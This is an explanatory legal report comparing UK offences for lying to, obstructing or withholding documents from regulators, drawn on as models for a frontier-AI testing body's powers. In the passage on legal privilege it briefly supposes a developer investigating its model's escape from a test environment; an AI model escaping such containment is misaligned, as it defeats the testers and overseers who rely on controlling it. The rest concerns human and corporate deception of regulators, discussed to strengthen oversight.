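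Paragraph (k) makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement, either when purporting to comply with a legal requirement to give information or to obtain a licence or other official document. Paragraph (l) makes it an offence to intentionally make a false entry in a register or other document that health and safety law requires, or to use such an entry with intent to deceive.

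Schedule 3A to the Act sets the maximum sentences. In the Crown Court, breaching an inspector's requirement, stopping a witness, making a false statement and making a false entry each carry up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. Magistrates can also try these offences, but their limit on prison terms is lower. Ministers change that limit from time to time, and raised it from six months to 12 in November 2024. Only magistrates can try intentional obstruction. The schedule sets its maximum at 51 weeks in prison, but a transitional rule reduces this to six months until ministers bring another provision into force, which they seem never to have done.

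Parliament added the schedule of penalties through the Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008, which took effect in January 2009. Before then, a person who lied to a safety inspector or obstructed one faced only a fine.

Obstruction carries a quarter of the maximum sentence for ignoring a demand, which is slightly odd because obstruction must be intentional and the other offence requires no fault. The difference gives inspectors a reason to be specific. If an inspector tells a company to produce a named document by Friday and it doesn't, the company has committed the more serious offence. If the inspector only asks for general cooperation and the company delays, the prosecutor probably has to prove intentional obstruction before magistrates. HSE can also demand information by formal notice under section 27. Ignoring the notice is punishable only by a fine, but lying in the reply could still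 bring two years in prison.

Paragraph (k) of the 1974 Act uses the word "false" but, unlike the later Acts, does not add "misleading", so a company might argue that it does not cover a carefully chosen half-truth. That argument would not always work. In *R v Kylsant* (1932), the chairman of a shipping company went to prison over a prospectus whose figures were accurate but which hid the company's recent losses, and the appeal court held that the document as a whole was false. Still, a drafter who wants to cover a developer that reports four reassuring test runs and omits the alarming fifth would do better to add "or misleading" than to rely on *Kylsant*.

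Paragraph (k) also applies only to a person who is purporting to comply with a requirement or trying to obtain an official document. HSE tells its inspectors that they may be able to get the evidence they need voluntarily. If a witness lies while giving evidence voluntarily, paragraph (k) probably doesn't cover the lie, and the prosecutor has to charge obstruction instead. A testing body that kept working informally, as AISI does, after it acquired legal powers would have the same problem.

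Section 33 has no specific offence of destroying documents either. A firm that shreds a document after an inspector has demanded it breaches the demand. Shredding it the day before the demand might be obstruction if an inspection is under way. Otherwise, it may not be an offence unless a regulation required the firm to keep the document.

### Competition

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigates cartels and companies that abuse a dominant position. Unlike a safety inspector, it needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before using its powers under the Competition Act 1998. It can then send anyone a written notice demanding documents or information (section 26), make individuals answer questions (section 26A), enter business premises without a warrant (section 27), and search offices or homes with one (sections 28 and 28A). Since January 2025, the CMA has been able to get a warrant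 for documents "accessible from" the premises, which matters because a company's files may be on a server in another country.

The Act now contains the following offences:

- **Obstructing an officer (section 42).** The obstruction must be intentional. If the officer entered without a warrant, the maximum penalty is a fine, even in the Crown Court. If the officer was searching under a warrant, it is two years in prison.
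- **Destroying documents (section 43).** This applies to a person who has received a formal demand for a document and then intentionally or recklessly destroys, falsifies or conceals it, or who causes or permits somebody else to. The maximum is two years.
- **False or misleading information (section 44).** The information must be false or misleading "in a material particular", meaning on a point that matters, and the person must know this or be reckless about it. The maximum is again two years.

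Section 44 is the best drafted of the false information offences in the three Acts, at least for model testing. It applies to information that someone gives the CMA "in connection with any function" under that Part of the Act, so it can cover a lie that a company volunteers as well as one in reply to a notice. It also covers lying to somebody else, knowing that the information will go to the CMA. An engineer who lies to the company's lawyers about figures meant for the CMA therefore commits an offence, even though the lawyers commit none by honestly passing the figures on.

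The same rule would help if a new regulator held the legal powers and AISI only supplied the technical evidence, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes. An offence worded like section 44 could cover a developer that lies to AISI knowing that AISI will pass its findings to the regulator. The prosecutor would have to prove that the developer knew this, which should be easy if every testing agreement states where the results will go.

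Section 43 is less useful, because it applies only after a formal demand. In the earlier example, the company's logs delete themselves after 30 days and it receives a demand on day 20. If someone at the company remembers the timer and lets it run, the company has arguably permitted the destruction of documents that it had to produce. Courts usually take "permit" to require some knowledge, so a company that had forgotten the timer would have a good argument that it didn't permit the destruction. If the logs had disappeared on day 19, before the demand arrived, section 43 wouldn't apply.

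### What moved from crime to civil penalty

Parliament has fully decriminalised only one old competition offence, failing to comply with a demand for documents, information or answers. Under section 42(1), this was a crime punishable by at most a fine, subject to defences such as reasonable excuse. The Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 removed the offence from 1 April 2014 and let the CMA impose civil penalties instead.

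Ministers argued in 2012 that civil fines would speed up competition cases, which seems right. A company that won't answer holds up the investigation immediately, whereas a criminal trial might take place two years later, require proof to the criminal standard and still end in a fine. The authorities could also point to merger inquiries, where they already had civil penalties for much the same conduct.

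The 2013 Act and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 both left obstruction, destruction of documents and false information as crimes. But since 1 January 2025, the new section 40ZE, added by the 2024 Act, has allowed the CMA to impose a civil penalty instead on anyone who does any of these things without a reasonable excuse. The CMA doesn't have to prove intention, knowledge or recklessness. A company that carelessly sends in a wrong figure, believing it to be right, commits no crime under section 44 but may still have to pay a civil penalty.

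The 2024 Act also added a duty to preserve documents. Under section 25B, a person who knows or suspects that the CMA is investigating, or is likely to, must not destroy, falsify or conceal relevant documents. Concealment includes destroying the means of reading a document, so deleting the only key to an encrypted log would breach the duty. The duty would cover the logs that disappeared on day 19 if the company knew or suspected that an investigation was under way or likely. However, Parliament made a breach a civil matter only.

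The maximum penalties also changed. From 2014 the CMA could impose at most £30,000, or £15,000 for each day of delay, which ministers came to think was too little to deter a large company. Those limits now apply only to persons that are not businesses, such as individual employees. For a business, the limit is 1% of turnover, and for failing to comply with a demand the CMA can add up to 5% of daily turnover for each day the failure continues. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could therefore face a fixed penalty of up to £100 million, plus up to nearly £1.4 million a day.

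A person can't be both convicted and given a civil penalty by the CMA for the same act. Once the CMA has proceeded against someone for a civil penalty, that person cannot be guilty of the matching offence, even if more incriminating evidence turns up later. In the other direction, only a conviction prevents the CMA from imposing a penalty, so it could apparently lose a criminal trial and then seek a civil penalty on the lower standard of proof.

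Between 2009 and 2025, Parliament made obstructing safety inspectors punishable by prison but decriminalised refusing to answer a competition inquiry. It may have treated the two differently because, unlike price-fixing, safety failures can kill people, or just because of who asked for the changes.

### Financial services

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Either can appoint investigators, who can demand documents and make people answer questions.

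Refusing to comply with a financial services investigator isn't itself an offence. Under section 177 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the investigator certifies in writing to the High Court that a person has failed to comply. If the court finds that the person had no reasonable excuse, it can treat the failure as though it were contempt of court. If the person is a company, the court can also treat a director or officer this way. Contempt carries up to two years in prison or an unlimited fine, but there is no jury and no criminal conviction.

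The journalist Jeremy Warner was punished under an earlier Act with a similar procedure. He had written articles about takeovers that government inspectors suspected involved insider dealing, and he refused to tell the inspectors who had given him his information. The House of Lords decided in December 1987 that he had no reasonable excuse, and the High Court fined him £20,000 the following month. He never named his source. Contempt can't make a determined person talk, but it does put pressure on people, because a judge can make clear that an early answer will reduce the punishment or avoid it.

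Another advantage of the procedure is that a judge looks at the demand before anyone is punished for ignoring it, so a company that thinks the demand is unreasonable can argue the point without risking a criminal record. Model testing would produce honest disputes of this kind, for example over whether a tester needs the unreleased version of a model, or needs it this week. The disadvantage is that a hearing takes time, and a developer that wants to launch in ten days may welcome the delay.

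The financial services offence of destroying documents applies earlier than its competition equivalent, because the investigator need not have asked for anything. Under section 177(3) of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a person commits the offence if he knows or suspects that an investigation is under way or likely, and destroys, falsifies or conceals a document that he knows or suspects would be relevant, or causes or permits someone else to do so. He has a defence if he shows that he had no intention of concealing the facts in the document from the investigator. These words appear to place the burden of proof on the accused, although courts have sometimes used the Human Rights Act to read similar words as requiring him only to raise the point, which the prosecution must then disprove. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys reports that a jury acquitted Konstantin Vishnyak,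 whom the FCA had prosecuted under this subsection for deleting WhatsApp while it was investigating him.

Section 177(4) makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly give information that is false or misleading on a material point. It applies only when the person is purporting to comply with a requirement under Part XI of the Act, which contains the regulators' powers to gather information and investigate. The maximum sentence for this offence, and for destroying documents, is two years in prison. Intentionally obstructing a search under a warrant is an offence under section 177(6). Only magistrates can try it, and the maximum sentence is three months.

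Firms also send their regulators a lot of information outside investigations, such as the regular returns that the FCA's rules require. Section 398 makes it an offence to mislead the FCA or PRA with false information in these cases, but only where no other provision of the Act already covers the conduct. The conduct and fault element are almost the same as under section 177(4), but the maximum penalty is only a fine. Part XXVII of the Act extends the offence to requirements under a list of other financial laws, including the Short Selling Regulations 2025.

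The same false number can therefore lead to two years in prison if the regulator demanded it under Part XI, but only a fine if the firm put it in a routine return. This distinction makes some sense because people who lie to an investigator usually know they are under scrutiny. But it would suit frontier AI poorly, because almost everything a developer tells a testing body before a launch would be routine, and a lie at that stage could do more harm than one told to investigators after an accident.

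### The three Acts compared

The table gives the maximum prison sentence for each kind of conduct. Where it lists only a fine or a civil penalty, the conduct is not punishable by imprisonment.

| Conduct | Health and safety | Competition | Financial services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer or to hand over documents | Crime, with no stated fault element; 2 years (fine only for a section 27 notice) | Civil penalty only | No offence, but the High Court can punish it like contempt; 2 years |
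| Stopping someone else from answering | Crime; 2 years | No specific offence | No specific offence |
| Destroying documents before any demand | No specific offence | Civil penalty only, if the person knows or suspects that an investigation is under way or likely | Crime, if the person knows or suspects that an investigation is under way or likely; 2 years |
| Destroying documents after a demand | Crime, as a breach of the demand; 2 years | Crime if intentional or reckless; 2 years, or a civil penalty | The same crime as before a demand; 2 years |
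| Giving false information | Crime if knowing or reckless; 2 years | Crime if knowing or reckless; 2 years, or a civil penalty | Crime if knowing or reckless; 2 years under Part XI, a fine in residual cases |
| Obstructing an officer who has no warrant | Crime if intentional; magistrates only; 6 months in practice | Crime if intentional; fine, or a civil penalty | No specific offence |
| Obstructing a search under a warrant | No search power | Crime if intentional; 2 years, or a civil penalty | Crime if intentional; magistrates only; 3 months |

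The maximum sentence for these offences is two years in prison, compared with ten years for fraud. None of the three Acts has a due diligence defence to the false information offence. The defence is unnecessary because a person who took proper care over an answer was neither lying nor reckless, and so did not commit the offence.

The offences in the table also leave a gap. The early protection for documents in competition and financial services law depends on an investigation, or at least the suspicion of one. A routine model test isn't an investigation, so a developer that deleted its unflattering test runs every evening, before any regulator asked for them, would probably commit no offence under wording copied from any of these laws. Health and safety law addresses this with duties to keep records. Ministers can make regulations that require firms to keep particular documents, section 33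 makes it an offence to breach those regulations, and a false entry in the records is a further offence. A rule that developers must keep the full list of their dangerous-capability tests would be more useful to a testing body than a broader offence of destroying documents.

### Can the authorities use a forced answer against the person who gave it?

Under all three Acts, people can be punished for refusing to answer questions. A suspect in a police station can stay silent, so the worry is that the state could have an inspector get answers that the police could not, and then use them as evidence at a trial.

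In 1987 government inspectors questioned Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewing company Guinness, about an illegal operation to support Guinness's share price during a takeover. Company law obliged him to answer, and a court could have punished him for contempt if he had refused. Prosecutors later charged him with offences including false accounting and theft, and read the transcripts of his interviews to the jury over three days. The jury convicted him. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the use of the transcripts had made the trial unfair because it infringed his right not to incriminate himself. The court rejected the government's argument that the complexity of corporate fraud and the public interest in punishing it justified using them.

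The court objected to how the prosecutors had used the answers at trial. Under the judgment, regulators can still compel an answer, act on it, publish findings that draw on it and use it to find other evidence. Parliament responded in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, which restricted the use at criminal trials of answers compelled under a long list of older statutes.

In financial services, section 174 of the 2000 Act stops prosecutors from using a person's compelled statement against them in most criminal trials, unless the accused raises it first. In competition law, section 30A applies a similar rule to answers individuals give under section 26A. The health and safety rule is older than *Saunders* and stricter. Under section 20(7) of the 1974 Act, an answer compelled by an inspector is not admissible in any proceedings against the person who gave it or their spouse or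 civil partner.

Lying in a compelled answer is still a crime. The right against self-incrimination protects people from having to help convict themselves of something they have already done, whereas someone who lies to an inspector commits a new offence during the interview and could have avoided it by telling the truth. The European Court accepted this reasoning in *Allen v United Kingdom* (2002). Allen had given the tax authorities a false statement of his assets after they demanded one, and he complained that the demand had forced him to incriminate himself. The court disagreed because the false statement was itself the offence and had not revealed an earlier one.

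A prosecutor can only prove a lie by showing the court what the accused said, so a complete ban on using compelled answers would make the false information offence unworkable. The two later Acts make express exceptions for this. Section 174 exempts prosecutions under section 177(4), section 398 and the Perjury Act from the ban, and section 30A allows the statement to be used in a trial for an offence under section 44.

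The 1974 Act has no such exception. Read literally, section 20(7) would stop a prosecutor from proving that a witness lied to a safety inspector under compulsion, even though section 33(1)(k) makes the lie an offence. A court might well avoid this result by holding that the ban covers only evidence of other offences, as Parliament can hardly have meant to create an offence that nobody could prove. But a defendant could still argue for the literal reading, so the drafters of a testing body's rules should copy the exception in the 2000 Act.

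The *Saunders* rule has little effect on documents. The court distinguished a suspect's answers from material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as a blood sample or documents seized under a warrant. Test logs, saved checkpoints and internal messages would normally count as independent material, because the company created them for its own purposes before anyone asked. A new written explanation of a test result, produced only because a regulator demands it, is closer to an answer. In model testing, records will often be better evidence than interviews, so a ban modelled on section 174 wouldn't hinder prosecutors much.

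Under all three Acts, companies can also withhold confidential communications with their lawyers. HSE tells its inspectors that this privilege covers a company's accident report if the company's dominant purpose in preparing it was to get legal advice about court proceedings, but not if the company wrote it simply because an accident had happened or to avoid another one. By the same logic, a developer that investigated its model's escape from a test environment in order to fix the flaw would have to hand over its report if a testing body had power to demand it. Having its lawyers commission the investigation would protect the report only if legal proceedings really were the main reason for it.

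The health and safety ban on using compelled answers as evidence protects only the person who answered and their spouse or civil partner. If an inspector compels an engineer to explain what went wrong, a prosecutor can't use the explanation against the engineer but can try to use it against the employer. An engineer who wants to talk may be safer answering a compulsory question than volunteering the information, because an employer would find it hard to justify dismissing someone for giving an answer the law required.

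## What do newer laws add, and who is personally liable?

Under any of the three older Acts, a prosecutor can convict a company of giving false information only by proving that somebody knew it was false or was reckless about it. This is often hard in a large company, where one person knows the truth, another writes the answer and a third signs it. Parliament has recently tried several ways to address this. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would let prosecutors convict a company without proving that anyone knew. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator make a company name a manager who is accountable for its replies. Since June 2026, companies have been guilty of almost any crime that their senior managers commit at work.

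### Self-driving vehicles

The Automated Vehicles Act is the closest thing in UK law to compulsory testing of AI models, because a developer has to satisfy the government that an AI system is safe and supply much of the evidence. The Transport Secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally while nobody is watching the road. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. Ministers can also require companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board to hold an operator's licence. The Act calls both kinds of company "regulated bodies".

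The offences come from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. According to the summary on the Scottish Law Commission's website, the Commissions wanted a no-blame culture in which companies learn from mistakes. If a car drives itself through a red light, the regulator should use fines, orders and suspensions rather than prosecute the company as if it were a human driver. But the regulator would depend heavily on what companies told it, so any lack of candour would undermine the process. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (2023) add that the Commissions had found gaps in the existing offences, including fraud, corporate manslaughter and health and safety offences.

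A company therefore commits none of the new offences by building a flawed car if it admits the flaw, but it may well commit one by misreporting the tests of a good car.

Section 24(1) makes it an offence for a regulated body, or a company applying to become one, to give the Secretary of State information that is false or misleading on a point relevant to safety. The offence applies even if nobody demanded the information, so it covers the original application, routine reports and emails that the company volunteers. Section 24(3) makes it an offence to fail to provide safety information that regulations or an information notice require. The maximum sentence for either offence is five years in prison, compared with two years in the older Acts, but the only penalty for a company is a fine.

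Neither offence requires the prosecutor to prove fault. Suppose a technician mislabels a file, and the company's application reports 3 failed night-time tests instead of 30. The prosecutor only has to prove that the figure was wrong and mattered to safety. The company is then guilty unless it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence. It might show who compared the application with the raw data and what the company did about earlier mistakes.

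A defendant could object that this burden conflicts with the presumption of innocence. In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), the Court of Appeal accepted a similar burden on employers under the 1974 Act, partly because the employer did not risk prison, so a manager facing five years in prison would have a stronger argument than Davies did.

Under section 24(6), information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's assessment of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The prosecutor need not show that it misled any official, and the company can't defend itself by saying that its own engineers thought the information unimportant. A wrong address for a tyre supplier wouldn't count, but leaving out 27 test failures clearly would. Read literally, the test also covers an error that makes a vehicle look more dangerous than it is, though a prosecution for that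 seems very unlikely. Reasonable observers mostly agree on what safe driving looks like, but they agree much less on what makes a frontier model safe.

Section 24(4) applies to anyone, including a junior employee, who destroys, suppresses or alters safety information to stop the government from getting an accurate version. The prosecutor has to prove that intention, and there is no due diligence defence. The offence covers only information that regulations or a notice require. However, ministers can require a company, as a condition of authorisation, to collect and share particular information, so the duty could exist from the first day, before any investigation.

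### Notices and interviews

Section 20 covers official notices, whether or not they concern safety, and carries a maximum sentence of two years. An information notice requires a regulated body to provide documents or other information by a set date. An interview notice requires it to make someone available to answer questions. The interview notice can name the person or describe a group, such as engineers who worked on the braking software, and it can cover anyone who has done paid work for the company.

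The company commits an offence if it fails to comply or gives an answer that is false or misleading in a material respect, again subject to a due diligence defence. Employees named in the notice have more protection. They commit an offence only if they stay away or refuse to answer without reasonable excuse, or if they knowingly or recklessly give a false answer. The limits on using compelled statements at trial are much the same as in financial services law.

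Section 20(5) makes it an offence for anyone to destroy, suppress or alter information in order to prevent an accurate reply to a notice, but it leaves some doubt about whether the notice must already have arrived. The subsection refers to "any information", which suggests that it need not have. But subsection (6) defines a reference to "information required to be provided by an information notice", which does not appear in subsection (5). The definition looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, but a defendant who wiped files a week before the notice came would rely on it. Anyone who borrows the section for another Act should resolve this mismatch first.

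If a company ignores a notice that requires safety information, it breaks both section 20 and section 24, and the prosecutor can choose the offence with the higher maximum sentence. The maximum therefore depends on whether the information matters to safety, whereas in financial services law it depends on whether an investigator had asked for the information.

### When somebody dies

Section 25 raises the maximum sentence to 14 years if a person dies or suffers serious injury. The Law Commissions thought there was a moral case for this, but saw that prosecutors would struggle to prove that a false statement had caused a death. The company might have made the statement many years earlier in a quite different setting.

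The prosecutor instead has to prove that accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, that an incident of that kind later happened while the vehicle was driving itself, and that it killed or seriously injured someone. Suppose a company suppresses two tests, one with a cyclist and one with a pedestrian, in which the car's sensors worked badly at night. According to the Scottish Law Commission's summary, the company should be liable if the same problem later makes the car hit a tree in the dark and kills the people inside, even though neither test involved a tree, but it should not be liable for a death in daylight.

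The accused has a defence if the original offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk by the time of the incident. A company that corrected its figures in March and fixed the sensors could rely on this defence after a crash in June.

Section 25 adds no fault element, so a company that never meant to mislead anyone but can't prove due diligence could face the aggravated charge.

### Are these offences in force?

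The offences were not in force in June 2026, when the official text of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 still marked the whole of Part 1 as prospective, and no later order seems to have started them. Ministers have started other parts of the Act. Changes to the law on tampering with vehicles and their software took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. A permit scheme for automated taxis and buses followed in May, but much of the framework still depended on further regulations in late July, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

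Ministers can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, and the consultation on the draft closed only in September. So Part 1 is a useful source of wording, but there is no evidence yet about how it works. No court has had to decide what a reasonable observer would think or how much checking counts as due diligence.

### The Online Safety Act

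The Online Safety Act covers social media, search engines and some other internet services, and its information offences are already in force. Under section 109, a person who receives an information notice from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, commits an offence by not complying with it. Someone who missed the deadline has a defence if it wasn't reasonably practicable to meet it and they have since taken all reasonable steps to comply.

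Section 109 also makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly give Ofcom an answer that is false in a material respect. It is also an offence to suppress, destroy or alter information required by the notice, intending to keep it from Ofcom, or to encrypt an answer so that Ofcom can't understand it. The encryption offence is a sensible addition, since a company could otherwise respond to a demand for logs with an unreadable file. Sections 111 and 112 contain related offences for audits, inspections and interviews. Under section 113, lying to Ofcom or destroying what it has asked for carries up to two years in prison.

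The treatment of managers is new. Ofcom can require a company to name, in its reply, a senior manager who is in a position to ensure compliance with the notice. If the company commits an offence under section 109, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty of an offence under section 110. The prosecutor has to prove that failure. Managers who did not know that the company had named them have a defence.

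Ministers could use section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to extend this scheme to AI services, but only to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or from people using AI to commit priority offences under the Online Safety Act. That might cover some tests of a model's safeguards, but not a general assessment of what the model can do. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by the end of 2026, unless they have laid draft regulations before it by then.

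### When is a company guilty of what its staff do?

A company has no mind, so it can know that an answer is false only if the law treats some person's knowledge as the company's. This matters a great deal for the false information offences in the older Acts and in the Online Safety Act, but hardly at all for an offence such as section 24(1), where the company gave wrong information and the prosecutor need not prove anyone's state of mind.

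For most of the last century, the courts looked for the company's "directing mind and will", which in practice meant the board and perhaps a few senior people to whom it had given full control. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a shilling off but ran out of the cheaper packets. An assistant put out full-price ones, the store manager didn't notice, and a customer had to pay the full price. Tesco argued that it had a proper system for preventing such mistakes and that the fault was another person's. The House of Lords agreed, because the manager of one shop among hundreds was not part of the company's directing mind and his carelessness therefore did not count as Tesco's.

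The rule was much harder on small firms than on large ones. In a firm of six people, a director who lies to an inspector is usually the firm's directing mind. In a large company, the people who deal with regulators may be several levels below the board. In 2018 the High Court refused to let the Serious Fraud Office revive fraud charges against Barclays over money it had raised from Qatari investors ten years earlier. Even the bank's chief executive and finance director did not count as its directing mind for those deals, because the board had not given them full authority over the transactions.

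Parliament first changed this for economic crime. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty if a senior manager committed a listed offence while acting within the scope of their authority. The list included conspiracy to defraud and offences under the Fraud Act, the Theft Act and the money-laundering laws, as the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Corporate criminal liability for all crime* notes, but it didn't include lying to a safety inspector.

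The 2023 Act also created an offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025. It can make a large company guilty when an employee commits fraud for the company's benefit. The offence requires an underlying fraud, so it would probably not cover most lies to a testing body, for the same reason that the Fraud Act does not cover them.

On 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced section 196 with a similar rule for every offence. If a senior manager commits a crime while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company commits it too, except for some conduct that takes place entirely abroad. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole organisation or a substantial part of it. According to an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' work, prosecutors can still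 use the old directing-mind rule as an alternative. The article adds that under the new rule they need not show that the company authorised, encouraged or knew about the conduct, only that the manager had authority to do that type of act. Answering a regulator's questions is an ordinary part of many senior jobs, so this condition should rarely be an obstacle.

Under the new rule, a company can be guilty even if it was the victim of its manager's crime, and real influence over decisions matters more than job title, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). Hargreaves (2026) warns company lawyers in *Section 250* that a good compliance programme is no defence. The least certain part is probably the phrase "substantial part", which Chambers expects defendants to dispute in the first prosecutions (*The Crime and Policing Act 2026*).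 Someone who runs all of a developer's safety work would seem to qualify, but the head of a 15-person team that tests for hacking might not, even if nobody else in the company understands the results.

Section 250 also doesn't let a prosecutor combine what different people knew. If a junior employee knows that an answer is false but an honest senior manager sends it, no senior manager has committed an offence, so the company isn't guilty under this rule. A company can therefore still escape liability if its senior managers are never told about a problem. A no-fault offence with a due diligence defence covers that case, because the company has to explain why they weren't told.

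### When is a manager guilty of what the company does?

A company's offence can also make its officers guilty. Under section 37 of the 1974 Act, if a company commits a health and safety offence, a director, manager, secretary or similar officer is guilty as well if it happened with that person's consent or connivance or because of that person's neglect. Section 400 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and section 72 of the Competition Act are similar. A director consents by knowing about the offence and agreeing to it, and connives by knowing about it and letting it happen. Neglect means failing to do something the job required. In *R v P* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a director can be guilty of neglect without knowing about a dangerous practice, if the circumstances should have made him ask.

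The word "manager" in these clauses covers only people with real authority to decide company policy. Francis Boal was assistant general manager of Foyles, a large London bookshop, and was in charge on the day inspectors found serious breaches of fire safety law. He pleaded guilty on his lawyer's advice, but in *R v Boal* (1992) the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because Parliament had not meant to reach someone who was only looking after the shop.

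A neglect clause has limited effect on false information offences, because a manager is guilty only if the company is. Where the company's offence requires knowledge or recklessness, someone whose state of mind counts as the company's must have known the information was false or been reckless about whether it was. A director who failed to supervise a dishonest engineer will usually not be liable, because the company has not committed an offence. The clause matters much more where the company can be guilty without fault, as under the Automated Vehicles Act.

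The Law Commissions decided not to make most managers liable for neglect there. They had first suggested copying section 37, but several developers objected that it could catch directors who had little to do with the safety case and miss the technical leads or engineers who might be most responsible for assessing safety. The developers had an interest in the outcome, but their point about technical staff seems right, and *Boal* supports it.

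Section 27 of the Automated Vehicles Act applies to anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how the company manages its activities as a whole or the activities that the information concerns. Someone who decides how the company tests its night-time sensors could count, whatever their job title. But these managers are guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it, so the prosecutor has to prove that they knew about the wrongdoing or deliberately ignored it.

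The rule for a nominated individual is much harsher. Section 15 allows but does not require regulations that make a company nominate someone to be responsible for the information it provides, although the Department for Transport described the role as compulsory. If the company commits an offence under section 20 or 24, section 26 makes the nominated individual guilty too, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent it. The Law Commissions considered making the prosecutor prove neglect instead, but decided against it because the nominated individual knows what checks took place and the prosecutor usually doesn't.

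When a court decides whether the nominated individual is guilty, it must ignore any due diligence defence that the company has. The individual can therefore go to prison for an offence of which the company is acquitted. This can be fair, because the company may have set up good checks that the individual failed to carry out.

### An engineer writes a false answer and a vice-president signs it

Suppose Part 1 is in force and a company has applied for authorisation of a self-driving car. In an information notice, the Department for Transport asks how often the car failed to detect a pedestrian at night. The junior engineer who drafts the reply finds 30 failures in the test logs but writes "3" because he fears the true figure will delay the launch. The vice-president in charge of vehicle safety signs the reply without opening the logs or suspecting that anything is wrong.

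The company has given false safety information and is guilty unless it proves due diligence. It could argue, as Tesco did, that its system was sound and one employee was at fault. But if one person signed off an engineer's safety figure without a second check, the company would struggle to show that its system was sound.

The vice-president's liability depends on whether the company has nominated her. If it has, she must prove her own diligence, which will be very difficult because she never looked at the logs. If it hasn't, she is guilty only if she consented or connived, and being careless or too busy doesn't amount to consent or connivance.

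The engineer isn't a regulated body, so he can't commit the section 24(1) offence. A prosecutor would probably say that he suppressed the other 27 failures to keep them from the government, which is an offence under section 24(4) for anyone. The prosecutor could also charge him with helping the company commit its offence, because he knew the figure was false. Neither charge would succeed if he had only miscounted. In *Callow v Tillstone* (1900), a vet carelessly passed a carcass as fit to eat, and the butcher was convicted of offering bad meat for sale. The court held that the vet had not helped the butcher commit the offence, because the vet hadn't known the meat was bad.

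The result changes a good deal if Parliament uses the wording of section 44 of the Competition Act instead, which requires knowledge or recklessness:

| | Under section 24 of the Automated Vehicles Act | Under an offence worded like section 44 of the Competition Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Guilty unless it proves due diligence | Not guilty, because no senior manager knew or was reckless |
| Vice-president | If nominated, guilty unless she proves due diligence; otherwise not guilty | Not guilty |
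| Engineer | Probably guilty of suppressing information | Guilty, because he lied to her knowing that the figure would go to the regulator |

Under the competition wording, only the most junior person is guilty. The Online Safety Act would protect the company and the vice-president in much the same way. Even if the company had named the vice-president to Ofcom, she couldn't be guilty of failing to prevent a false information offence the company hadn't committed.

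Now suppose the vice-president did open the logs, saw the 30 failures and signed anyway. Under the competition wording, she has knowingly given false information. If she counts as a senior manager, section 250 makes the company guilty as well, and its compliance programme is no defence. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a prosecutor could argue that she too had suppressed the failures, which would make the company guilty in the same way, with no due diligence defence.

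If the car later kills a pedestrian at night, the vice-president who suspected nothing could face a much more serious charge. Section 25 applies to any person who has committed an offence under section 24. Read literally, that includes a nominated individual who is guilty only because she couldn't prove that she had checked, and the maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. A judge would be very unlikely to pass a sentence anywhere near that on someone who had been careless rather than dishonest, but a sensible executive would still think hard before taking the job. The regulations must require her consent to the nomination, so she could refuse unless the company gave her access to the logs and enough staff to check them.

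## How often are people prosecuted for misleading a regulator?

UK prosecutors rarely charge anyone with lying to a regulator, and the related cases they win mostly end in a small fine. The maximum sentences of two or five years are therefore a poor guide to the likely outcome. Cases about deceiving a technical assessor are the closest to misleading a model tester, and the most useful ones come from the Grenfell Tower Inquiry and the United States.

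### Builders, roofers and gas fitters

HSE completed 246 criminal prosecutions in 2024/25 and won convictions in 96% of them. Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), a law firm's note on the agency's July meeting, reports 250 prosecutions for the latest 12 months and a conviction rate of 88%. These totals cover all health and safety offences. The cases that HSE and the trade press have publicised suggest that only a few a year involve obstruction, missing information or forged documents.

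In February 2025 two HSE inspectors saw people climbing onto a cottage roof in Staffordshire from the bucket of an excavator. The site manager, David Lane, gave his name as James Bond, claimed to own the cottage and threatened the inspectors with violence. When the inspectors returned with police a week later, Lane told his workers to say only that they were his relatives and were not at work. HSE charged him with two counts of obstruction, and magistrates convicted him in his absence. Much of what he had said was untrue, but because HSE charged obstruction, it did not have to prove that he had lied in answer to a legal demand.

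David Taylor, the managing director of a firm building timber-frame houses in Stoke-on-Trent, refused to give an inspector information about the site and delayed the investigation by several months, according to HSM's *Director fined after obstructing HSE investigation* (2023). Of these cases, his most closely resembles a developer stalling a model test.

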